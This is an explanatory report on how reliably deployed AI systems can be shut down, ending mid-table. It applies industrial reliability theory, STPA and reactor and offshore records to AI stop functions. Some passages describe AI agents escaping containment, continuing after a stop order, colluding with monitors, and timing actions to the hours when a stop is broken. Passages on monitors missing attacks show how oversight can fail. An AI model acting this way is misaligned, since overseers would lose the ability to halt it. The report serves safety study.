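# How reliably deployed AI systems can be shut down

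## What shutting down a deployed AI system involves

Shutting down a deployed AI system means halting it after people have begun to use it, whether because it is doing harm, someone is misusing it, or a government has ordered it off. The system consists of a trained model and the software, accounts, tools and hardware that people use to access the model or that the model uses to act. In public discussion, people tend to assume that the company behind a model can always halt it. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people "always have something to stop them".

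Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, discussed cutoffs in an interview for Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?* He said of a cutoff at a single site, "You literally unplug a cable," but called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". How easily anyone can stop an AI system depends on how many cables they would have to unplug, who owns those cables and what else depends on them.

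The assumption breaks down into five conditions, and a stop succeeds only if all of them hold:

1. Somebody notices the danger in time.
2. Somebody with the authority to order a stop decides to order it.
3. The order reaches every running copy of the system.
4. The system stays off.
5. Stopping does less harm than letting the system run.

The stop function is everything that has to work for a deployed AI system to be shut down: noticing the danger, deciding to stop the system, carrying out the stop and confirming that it worked. A kill switch, meaning a button or a command, only carries out the stop. A demand is an occasion that actually requires a stop, and reliability engineers rate a stop function by its probability of failure on demand.

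Even noticing trouble is hard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Scribner, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the figures don't show how often monitors miss trouble in ordinary use.

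People also fail to act on dangers in plain view. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station and whose clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. Airline pilots are required to abandon unstable landing approaches, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. A company with an AI product has more reasons to hesitate than a passer-by, since it loses money and customers when it shuts the product down. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial.

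### From a user's request to a running model

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as an application that combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. A model exists as weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference.

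When an employee of an insurance company asks the company's assistant to summarise a claim, for example, the request first goes to an application run by the insurer or a software supplier. The application adds standing instructions, fetches the claim file and sends everything to an application programming interface (API), the address at which a model service accepts requests from other programs. It also sends a key, in effect a long password, that identifies the insurer's account. The host, whose computers run the model, checks the key and passes the request to one of many servers, each with access to a copy of the model's weights on its chips. The chips compute an answer, filters may screen it, and the text goes back to the employee. The same chips also serve other customers, often at the same time.

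The insurer is the deployer, the party that puts the system to use, and the developer is the party that trained the model. One company can be developer, host and deployer, as when it runs its own chat service. Three companies can also split the roles, in which case the developer may have no direct control over any of the machines involved.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools, with little human involvement. Suppose the insurer sets one up to settle small claims overnight. At two each morning, a scheduled task starts a program, which engineers often call a harness. The program sends the model a list of open claims, carries out the action named in the reply, and sends back the result to get the next step. It also holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the insurer's mailbox and payment system.

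Perez points out that when a model writes an email, the program that holds the account has to send it. That program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it, whatever text the model produces. If the host only stops answering the program's requests, however, the insurer's program still has its passwords, its schedule and a half-finished list of claims. To avoid interruptions, the insurer may also have set it up to send the same requests to another company's model.

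### Levels of intervention and their owners

A stop can therefore act at many points along the chain. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer that the research centre CSET at Georgetown University published in November 2026, call these points intervention levels. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order, and who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. At each level the available actions run from surgical to blunt. Applied to the insurer, the scheme looks roughly like this:

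| Level | Who controls it | Narrow and broad actions | What the stop can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Host or application supplier | Suspend one user; suspend the whole company | The same user under a new account |
| Application | Deployer or software supplier | Switch off one feature; take the application offline | Other programs that use the same key |
| Credentials | Deployer and the services that accept them | Revoke one password; revoke all that the agent's program holds | Work that other services have already accepted |
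| Model service | Host, which may also be the developer | Refuse requests for one model; stop all inference | Copies on other hosts, and the agent's program |
| Network | Deployer, host or internet provider | Block one address; disconnect many | Activity that does not cross the blocked connection |
| Chip | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip; disconnect a whole group | Copies on other chips |
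| Data centre | Data-centre operator | Cut power to one part; cut power to the site | Copies at other sites |

A developer that hosts its own model controls the model service and its customers' accounts. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist cited in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), considers an emergency shutdown of such a centralised system possible both in theory and in practice. He expects shutdown to be much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software, machines or systems. Perez makes a stronger claim about agents, that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

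Every copy of an AI system needs hardware, so controls inside the chips could help to shut copies down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the possible data-centre controls. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a keep-alive signal that each chip would have to receive every minute to keep working. Withholding the signal would stop only the chips that manufacturers had built to need it, and it would stop a shared chip for all of its customers.

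How narrowly responders can target a shutdown depends on what they know. Feldgoise and colleagues advise that, before ordering one, responders may need to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. If the source is a malicious customer of a commercial model, the host may have most of this information and can block an internet address or restrict access to the API. If an agent has escaped a contained environment without the deployer's knowledge, responders may need several broader stops at once, with more coordination among their owners. Missing information makes a broader shutdown more likely. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models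 from everyone.

Broad stops also do damage. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told RTL Today that cutting off computing power becomes harder to use as a kill switch as institutions come to depend on AI, since legitimate functions "will also grind to a stop". A fallback reduces the damage by having another system or a manual procedure take over when the AI stops. The insurer could go back to settling claims by hand if it still employs people who know how.

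In other settings, stopping is itself dangerous. Perez explains that a running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that an abrupt halt can release them. Operators therefore bring the plant down in a fixed order to a safe state, where it no longer does harm but is not always switched off. An AI system that controls physical equipment has the same problem.

A system can also shut down when it doesn't need to, which is called a spurious stop. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can exploit a stop that anyone can trigger, so making stops easier to order has a downside.

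### One session, one customer, one version, every copy

"Shutting down" an AI system can mean turning off the whole model or restricting only some of its uses. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) urged developers to build the capacity to quickly restrict a deployed model for all or some of its functions or users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists their five kinds of restriction: limits on particular users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and use cases, and shutdown of the model. Products and draft law now make similar distinctions. According to Scribner, a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, can halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, treats stopping inference, ending user access and suspending one account as separate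 abilities.

Stopping a session ends one conversation or one run of an agent, and the user can usually start another immediately. The host stops a customer by refusing that customer's API key. This doesn't affect other customers, and the blocked customer may be able to continue with a new account or a different supplier.

Withdrawal usually means that a developer or host removes one model version from use, while older and newer versions stay available. Product names don't reliably show which model has been removed, because several products can use the same weights. Perez notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so removing only one name would have left the model running under the other.

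Stopping every copy takes much more work. The model has to be shut down at each host that offers it, at each private installation on a customer's site and, if the developer has released open weights that anyone may download, on each computer where someone has saved them. Refusing requests at the developer's own API does not stop any of these copies. Copies that spread by themselves would be even harder to stop. Papernot told RTL Today that, for an AI-driven computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, "device by device by device".

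A system can also start running again after a stop of any size. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and access rights. After revocation alone, the agent's registration and trust relationships may survive, leaving a dormant threat if an attacker has compromised that identity. For the insurer, de-provisioning would mean ending tonight's run, deleting the two o'clock schedule and removing the agent from every access list.

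### Work that outlasts the model

Even if a model stops completely and stays stopped, work it started may continue. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that, before anyone intervenes, an agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs independently. Saved instructions and altered settings can affect other programs after the original run has ended. Stopping the agent can also trigger new activity if a program is set to start when the agent stops sending a regular signal.

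Lu's remedy is a coordinated shutdown. A controller records all the work each agent starts or delegates, and the agents cannot alter these records. To shut down an agent, the controller first disables any task set to run if the agent goes silent, then stops the agent. It also cancels running and pending tasks, removes schedules and revokes access. A separate verifier then looks for surviving processes, tasks and permissions. In an emergency, this check follows the stop to avoid delaying it. If the records are incomplete, the shutdown may also have to interrupt unrelated work. Lu wrote this for test environments, where operators control most of what surrounds the agent. Deployers have less control when their agents use outside banks, mail services and cloud accounts.

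The usual signs that an AI system has been shut down do not guarantee that everything it started has stopped. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's original access token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but the agent had already placed a message in another provider's queue and made a reservation there. A remote program can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. Deleting that program would be the wrong fix because it may also be doing authorised work for someone else.

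Each sign that a system has stopped confirms only one part of the shutdown. A confirmed cancellation shows that some service accepted or attempted the request to cancel. Process exit shows that one program ended, but not whether tasks it had already passed on have stopped. Revoking a token invalidates that token, but may not invalidate credentials derived from it or stop operations that no longer check it. In all six agent frameworks tested in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), an action already under way could still take effect after the user had seen the run reported as cancelled.

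Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at each outside service that rejects new actions under the withdrawn authority. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through in runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that withdrew the authority only at its source. Runs that added the barrier blocked it. The method requires every service involved to cooperate. If a service cannot show what it has accepted or still holds, the protocol returns "indeterminate". It does not count a timeout as success.

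Lu observes that once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, shutting it down may not undo the effect. If the insurer's agent has paid the wrong claimants, stopping it prevents further payments, but the insurer still has to recover the money.

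## Reliability theory: the chance that a shutdown works when it is needed

Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries rely on automatic shutdowns that may not be needed for years, and they have methods for calculating how likely such a shutdown is to fail. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a storage tank. A control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If it opens the filling valve by mistake, the tank may overflow, so the operator installs a separate safety instrumented system to prevent that.

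A safety instrumented system has three parts. A sensor measures the level in the tank, a logic solver (typically a small industrial computer) compares it with a limit, and a final element, the shutdown valve, cuts off the flow. The system sits idle as long as the ordinary controls work, so if the valve has seized, nobody finds out until someone tests it or the tank overfills.

In an AI stop function, a monitoring program or a user's complaint takes the place of the sensor, and the person or program that decides whether to stop the system takes the place of the logic solver. The final element may be a revoked password, a refused API key or a disconnected server. Under guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the safety system includes everything the function needs, including utilities such as power. By that rule, an AI company would have to count the on-call engineer's phone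 and the administration console's login page as parts of its stop function.

### Integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for these systems. The general one is IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), adapts it for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. India adopted the first edition of IEC 61511 unchanged, and that text, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2003), sets four safety integrity levels for stop functions that people rarely need. Each level covers a tenfold range of the average probability of failure on demand (PFD):

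| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | One failure expected in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Under the same standard, designers may claim that an ordinary control system that does not meet these requirements reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, which corresponds to a PFD above 0.1. When a person carries out part of the stop, designers have to include that person's availability and reliability in the calculation.

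"Rarely" here means no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, engineers instead use the rate of dangerous failures per hour, because the function will soon be needed after a hidden fault develops. This rate suits account suspension at a host that suspends abusive accounts every day. Withdrawing an entire model is much rarer, so PFD is the natural measure for it.

### How hidden faults build up between tests

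Diagnostic programs detect some faults within moments. Other faults are dangerous and stay hidden, like the seized valve, which looks the same as a working valve while it is open. Operators look for these faults with proof tests, which are periodic trials of the stop function.

Suppose that hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate λ, and that a proof test every T hours finds and repairs all of them. The chance that a fault is present t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the number is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. Since a demand can come at any moment in between, the average is what counts:

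PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand use a rate of 2 faults per million hours. At that rate, a component would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before one revealed a fault. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.009, which is within the range for level 2. If the operator tests the same equipment only every five years, the PFD rises to about 0.044, which is within the range for level 1.

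The PFD is also the average share of time the stop is not working. At a PFD of 0.009, the tank has no working protection for about 77 hours a year, and nobody knows which hours those are.

Real tests miss some faults. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, a modelling paper from 2015, allows for faults that it assumes only a real demand will reveal. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the hidden faults, and the other 10% stay until an overhaul every ten years. The PFD becomes 0.9 × 0.00876 + 0.1 × 0.0876, or about 0.017, nearly twice as high as with perfect tests. Similarly, an AI company that tests its shutdown on a spare server learns that the command works on that server, but not whether its list of live servers is complete.

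### A second channel

Operators can install two complete channels, each able to stop the process alone. The stop then fails only if both have hidden faults. If the faults are independent, the chance of this is about (λt)² at time t and averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. With the same fault rate and yearly tests, the PFD drops from 0.009 to about 0.0001, an 86-fold reduction.

The channels are seldom that independent. One technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or the same corrosive gas may attack both valves. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and usually describe it with a single number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The formula then has one term for separate faults and one for shared faults:

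PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 10%, separate faults contribute 0.00008 and shared faults 0.00088, which gives a PFD of about 0.001. The second channel therefore reduces the PFD by a factor of about nine instead of 86. A third channel would hardly help, because it would not reduce the contribution from shared faults.

A β of 10% is realistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the type of equipment. For shutdown valves it proposed 12%, where an industry handbook had assumed 5%. In the two-channel example, raising β from 5% to 12% increases the PFD from about 0.0005 to 0.0011 and lowers the stop from level 3 to level 2. The study concluded that earlier predictions for duplicated systems may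 have been too optimistic.

Some designs do much worse. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a paper on nuclear power plants, describes a method that scores a design in eight categories. The resulting β ranges from 0.1% for the best marks in every category to 30% for the worst. At 30%, a second channel would only cut the example stop's chance of failure to about a third.

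Several ways to stop an AI system can easily share a cause of failure. Two shutdown commands that need the same login service both fail when that service is down. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from public documents how a typical AI company oversees the coding agents it uses internally. The monitor that watches the agent is itself a frontier AI model, and companies recognise a risk that the two will collude because they are built alike. The company's policies on permissions, code review and alert thresholds can also weaken together, because pressure to work faster gives staff a reason to relax all of them.

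### Late stops and unnecessary stops

A stop that comes too late is also a failure, so IEC 61511 requires designers to specify how quickly the safety system must bring the process to a safe state. Part 2 of the standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), gives the example of closing a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar.

For an AI system, the response time includes the time to raise an alert, read it, decide what to do, contact whoever controls the machines and carry out the shutdown. In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour. Some runs last for hours or a whole day, and a review that begins after a run ends cannot stop it. Companies also use filters that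 block individual actions immediately, but these catch only what their designers built them to detect. Carlucci and colleagues recommend slowing the agent down or holding back its outputs until oversight can keep up.

Designers also have to set a maximum rate of spurious stops, and this limit pulls against reliability. With two channels, a plant can stop when either one calls for it or only when both do. With three, it can go by a majority. Using the same fault rate, yearly tests and a β of 10%, the choices compare as follows:

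| Stop when | PFD | Exposure to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel calls for it | 0.009 | One false alarm stops the plant |
| Either of two channels calls for it | 0.001 | About twice as many false alarms can stop it |
| Both of two channels call for it | 0.017 | Two false alarms must coincide |
| Any two of three channels call for it | 0.001 | Two false alarms must coincide |

Approval rules work the same way. Suppose each of two executives has a 10% chance of responding too late, independently of the other. If both have to approve a stop, the chance of a late decision is 19%. If either can order it alone, the chance is 1%. The second executive adds little if both are waiting for the same report. Letting more people stop a system on their own also raises the chance that someone stops it by mistake.

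False alarms are a serious problem for AI monitoring because services can run so many sessions. A monitor that wrongly flags one session in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily sessions. If each one led to a stop, customers would complain and staff would begin to doubt the monitor. One of the failure scenarios described by Carlucci and colleagues is an unnecessary stop that erodes trust and makes people less willing to order or obey the next one. A more sensitive monitor can therefore miss fewer dangers but lead to more late decisions.

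### The chain applied to an AI stop

A shutdown works only if its sensor, logic and final element all work, so Lundteigen and Rausand add the three parts' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) to get the PFD of the whole system. Addition is accurate only when each PFD is small. For larger PFDs, the exact method is to multiply the three parts' chances of success.

For an AI stop, suppose the company has a 20% chance of missing the danger. When it does notice, it has a 10% chance of deciding too late, and when it decides in time, the order has a 1% chance of failing. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a deployed AI system. The stop succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 71%, so it fails about 29% of the time. The effect of improving one part depends heavily on which part it is:

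| Illustrative case | Danger missed | Decision too late | Order fails | Whole stop fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 1% | 29% |
| Switch ten times better | 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 28% |
| Fewer missed dangers | 5% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| Fewer missed dangers and late decisions | 5% | 2% | 1% | 8% |

A tenfold better switch barely changes the result, while better detection almost halves the failures. Only the last case falls within the range for level 1. The PFD cannot fall below 0.1 as long as one decision in ten comes too late, however good the monitor and the switch are. In the starting case, a company that needed to stop its system once every two years could expect a failed stop about every seven years.

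The example is optimistic in one respect, because it counts a stop as successful once the company has carried out the order. If there were also a 5% chance that a copy of the system survived or started again, the total chance of failure would rise from 29% to 32%. For a model with published weights, the chance of a surviving or restarted copy would be far higher and would largely determine the result.

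The later percentages apply only to cases that reached those steps. A company is likely to notice blatant misuse and act on it quickly, but a subtle problem is harder to spot and to agree on. Applying decision times from obvious cases to subtle ones would therefore underestimate how long those decisions take.

### How many successful tests are enough

A company that wants to replace illustrative figures with real ones could test its stop repeatedly. If the true PFD is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials that a stop with a PFD of 0.01 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

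0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 299

It takes 299 trials without a failure to support level 2, which requires a PFD below 0.01. The same reasoning gives 29 trials for a PFD below 0.1 and 2,995 for one below 0.001. If one trial fails, the number needed for level 2 rises from 299 to 473.

A few successes are weak evidence that a shutdown is reliable. Ten in a row are compatible, at the same confidence, with a stop that fails a quarter of the time, and a single success rules out only a PFD above 95%. When a developer has withdrawn one model without difficulty, outsiders have learned that withdrawal is possible but almost nothing about how often it would fail.

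At one trial a week, 299 trials would take nearly six years. A program could run that many in an afternoon, but it would test only the switch, which was the part least likely to fail in the worked example. Trials of the whole stop function have to include the people who notice a problem and decide whether to shut the system down, preferably without warning them, and few companies would put their staff through hundreds of such trials.

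The trials must also differ from one another as real demands do. In Anthropic's test of its monitors, 28 of the 40 simulated attacks had the same outcome in all ten runs, so the last nine runs of each of those attacks added no information. The 400 trials therefore reveal much less about new attacks than 400 different attacks would have.

Process engineers reduce the problem by pooling records from similar equipment. Hauge and colleagues, for example, could use records from 1,120 shutdown valves of broadly similar design. But an AI company's stop function is usually the only one of its kind, with its own software, staff and contracts, so another company's successful shutdowns are weak evidence about whether it will work.

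### Where the formulas stop applying

Lundteigen and Rausand assume in their formulas that channels fail independently and at a constant rate, and that each test and repair leaves the equipment as good as new. Valves and relays fit these assumptions fairly well, since engineers can observe large numbers of them and estimate how fast they wear out. Some parts of an AI shutdown system fit them too, such as the circuit breaker that cuts power to a rack of servers.

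Software does not wear out. Its failures are what IEC 61511 calls systematic, meaning they follow from a definite cause, such as a design error, and continue until someone changes the design or procedure. If a shutdown script contains the wrong account name, it will fail every time it runs. A copy on a second server will fail too, so β is 100% and the second channel adds no reliability. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says such failures "cannot be statistically quantified" because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. The standard instead sets rules for design, review and modification to prevent them.

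AI systems also change much faster than valves. A deployer may add tools, permissions and a new model version within weeks, and each change can introduce a fault that the last test could not have found. Carlucci and colleagues write that when a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old model. Part 2 of IEC 61511 advises operators to check periodically that their assumed fault and demand rates still hold. If an AI system changes every week, about fifty changes would accumulate between yearly checks.

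The most serious difficulty is that the system may act against the stop. The PFD is an average over all the moments at which a demand might come. This suits a tank, because when it overflows doesn't depend on whether the stop is working. In the example with yearly tests, the stop was out of action for 77 hours a year. An attacker or an agent that could identify those hours and wait for them would defeat the stop every time, even though its PFD was below 1%. Coding agents inside AI companies have some of the information they would need to do this, since they can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, according to Carlucci and colleagues.

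Certifying an entire AI stop function at, say, level 2 based on these formulas would therefore be misleading. The general lessons are more dependable because they don't depend on a value for λ. Untested stops accumulate hidden faults, duplicates that share a weakness add little reliability, and the least reliable step limits the reliability of the whole chain.

Carlucci and colleagues considered quantifying the risk of losing control of an AI system and concluded that the necessary inputs are not yet available. For cyber misuse, analysts can use an established catalogue of attack methods and decades of threat intelligence. For loss of control, analysts have no agreed way to break the path to disaster into steps, and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. Tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are still too immature to make up for this.

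### Analysing the control loop instead

They turned to methods that do not need failure rates. One of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
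2. Draw the control structure, showing who can give which orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. Ask of each order how it could be unsafe: by its absence, by its presence, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or by lasting too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe order could come about, and how a correct order could fail to take effect.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic company with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent itself. Both the team and the engineer can kill a running copy of the agent. The team may fail to give the kill order when the agent is producing harmful output, give it when the agent is working normally, or give it after the harmful output is out. An engineer may also give it too early, before it is clear that the agent has stopped responding. Because the agent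 counts as a controller, the analysis also covers its unsafe actions, such as continuing to write code after an order to stop.

In the fourth step, a language model generated about 250 ways in which these failures could happen, which the team checked. A second instance of the model then grouped them into broader scenarios. Many concern the kill order, and they fall at different points in the control loop. A company could look for most of them with drills, though no single drill would cover them all:

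| Point in the loop | Scenarios from Carlucci and colleagues | A drill that could expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A warning waits in a queue, or staff overlook it among routine alerts | Plant a realistic warning in the live alert stream |
| Decision | Approval takes too long; staff expect to pay a price for stopping the agent | Hold an unannounced exercise with the people who decide |
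| Delivery | The connection is broken; the agent has moved to another machine | Order a stop soon after moving a live instance |
| Effect | Programs that the agent started keep running; other systems have already picked up its output | Search for surviving activity after the stop |

A PFD calculation would easily miss the second row. If an approval procedure works exactly as written but takes two hours, no component has failed, so there is no failure rate λ to look up. STPA catches the problem because analysts explicitly check in the third step whether an order could come too late.

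The analysis produces a list of hazards and matching design requirements. One hazard is an agent that works faster than the company can detect and intervene, so oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. Another is that other systems come to depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can shut it down safely. In that case, the company must restore its ability to shut the agent down before letting it continue with safety-relevant work.

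A related method, which looks for gaps in how an organisation describes its own controls, revealed a more basic problem. The public documents describe a power to pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model, but don't name anyone who holds it. They do name an executive who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have someone in charge of pausing but not have published this. If they don't, the stop function includes ways to detect a problem and to stop the model, but no one responsible for deciding to stop it.

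STPA's results depend on judgement, and other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions of a generic company, so they identified ways a stop could fail but did not confirm that any company's stop does fail in those ways. They also declined to rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often each occurs. A regulator could learn from such an analysis that a kill order may come too late, but not how likely that is each time a shutdown is needed.

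Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track, among other things, how much agent activity their monitors cover and how long it takes to intervene after an alert. Companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then start to replace the 20% and the 10% in the worked example with measured values.

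## Industrial records: test data and accidents in which shutdown failed

Nuclear and offshore operators have tested and used emergency stops for decades, and regulators have recorded how often the stops failed. AI companies lack such measured failure rates. The records mostly cover the equipment that carries out a stop, so accident inquiries are better evidence of how people notice danger and decide to act.

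### Reactor shutdowns in the United States

A reactor protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and water levels. If one of them crosses a limit, the system inserts control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. Engineers call this shutdown a trip or a scram. In a pressurised-water reactor, electric power holds the rods above the core. During a trip, circuit breakers cut that power and the rods fall in. A general power failure would also drop them. Engineers call this design fail-safe because many faults stop the reactor instead of leaving it running.

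The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a separate study of these systems for each of four reactor manufacturers. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) examined Westinghouse reactors in *Reliability Study*, and Eide, Beck and colleagues (1999) examined General Electric reactors in a second report with the same title. All four studies counted unplanned trips from power, which are real demands on the system. Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 such trips and General Electric reactors had 1,277 between 1984 and 1995. Combustion Engineering reactors had 612 and Babcock & Wilcox reactors had 231 between 1984 and 1998. The whole system did not fail in any of these 3,965 trips.

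If the four designs are similar enough to pool, that record supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below about 0.0008 with 95% confidence, which is within the range for safety integrity level 3. The 231 Babcock & Wilcox trips alone support only a PFD below about 0.013. Few industries have such good direct evidence about a complete emergency stop, but even the pooled record can't show whether the true PFD is just below 0.0008 or far lower.

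The researchers also built fault trees, diagrams of all the combinations of component failures that would prevent a trip. For Westinghouse, they took failure rates from about 15,000 incident and equipment records. The model gave a PFD of 0.000022, or about one failure in 45,000 demands, assuming no operator tripped the reactor by hand. For General Electric, the figure was 0.0000058, or about one in 170,000. Common-cause failures contributed about 95% of the Westinghouse figure and more than 99.9% of the General Electric one. The lowest estimates therefore depend almost entirely on judgments about how often one cause disables many parts at once, and no plant has had enough trips to check them.

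The equipment broadly worked as well in real trips as in tests, but real trips also exposed faults. In 1985 and 1991, an electronic card failed during a trip at a Westinghouse reactor and disabled one of the two channels that could signal the breakers to open. Both times, the other channel stopped the reactor. In 1989, maintenance work damaged both cards at one plant, which would have disabled the automatic trip entirely. The reactor was already shut down, and staff found the damage before restarting it.

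A successful trip can also hide a fault. Each breaker has two devices that can open it, and according to the NRC's Babcock & Wilcox study, a failure of one during a trip generally goes undetected because the other opens the breaker. At Combustion Engineering plants, real trips revealed only two component failures in fifteen years, while routine tests and inspection rounds revealed most of the rest. Similarly, if an AI company blocks an account and revokes its key at the same moment, traffic could stop without anyone learning whether both measures worked.

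### Offshore valves

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, collects safety equipment test results from every production operator on the country's continental shelf. The equipment includes shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect platforms to seabed pipelines. These valves are meant to keep a pipeline's contents from feeding a fire on the platform. Havtil's *Risikonivå Utviklingstrekk 2025* reports that they failed 10 of 1,316 tests in 2025, or 0.8%. Adding up the annual figures since 2002 gives 469 failures in 34,966 tests, or 1.3%. Because faults build up between tests, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about half that share.

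Pooled figures make the typical platform look more reliable than it is, because operators that test often and have few failures dominate the total. When Havtil (2026), the English summary of the same survey, weights each platform equally, the average failure share for riser valves in 2025 is 1.6%, twice the pooled figure and above the industry norm of 1%. The average platform ran only 19 of these tests that year, so a single failure would raise its share to about 5%. A regulator that looked only at the pooled figure, which meets the norm, would miss that workers on some platforms relied on valves that did not meet it.

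The maintenance and testing behind the figures also change. From 2024 to 2025, the backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed platforms nearly doubled, and several platforms fell behind their own schedules for safety-critical work. Operators now test gas detectors about half as often as they did at the peak, which they partly explain by longer test intervals. More frequent testing lowers the share of tests that fail, as Havtil points out, so two operators with equally good valves can report different failure shares.

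The operators chose when to run these tests. In a fire, a valve may have to close against a damaged pipe, in great heat and without its normal power supply, and Havtil's tables do not show how often valves close under those conditions.

### Blowout preventers

The gap between test results and performance in emergencies is widest for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves and rams that drillers place on top of a well to close it if oil or gas surges up. Norwegian operators reported 16 failures in 2,915 tests in 2025, or 0.5%. The failure rate has varied widely, from 27 failures in 463 tests in 2005 to none in 6,593 tests across 2015 and 2016, partly because operators changed what they reported.

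Most of a blowout preventer's parts close around the drill pipe. If that fails, the last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that cut through the pipe and seal the well. A routine test can show that the blades move and hold pressure, but cutting pipe is much harder. The National Academies' *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) describes a 2002 study by West Engineering Services for the US offshore regulator. Only seven of the fourteen cases West looked at included a test of whether the ram could cut the pipe. Five of the seven rams succeeded in the workshop. After allowing for the higher pressure at the seabed, West counted three successes in six.

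Shear rams are also largely unable to cut the thick joints between lengths of drill pipe. E&P's *Deepwater Horizon Disaster Could Drive BOP Redesign* reports that these joints make up 5% to 8% of the drill string. If a crew had no time to move the pipe, the ram's chance of hitting a joint would be at least that high. This alone would cause about ten times as many failures as Norwegian operators find in their tests.

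| Stop or component | Trials | Failures | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|
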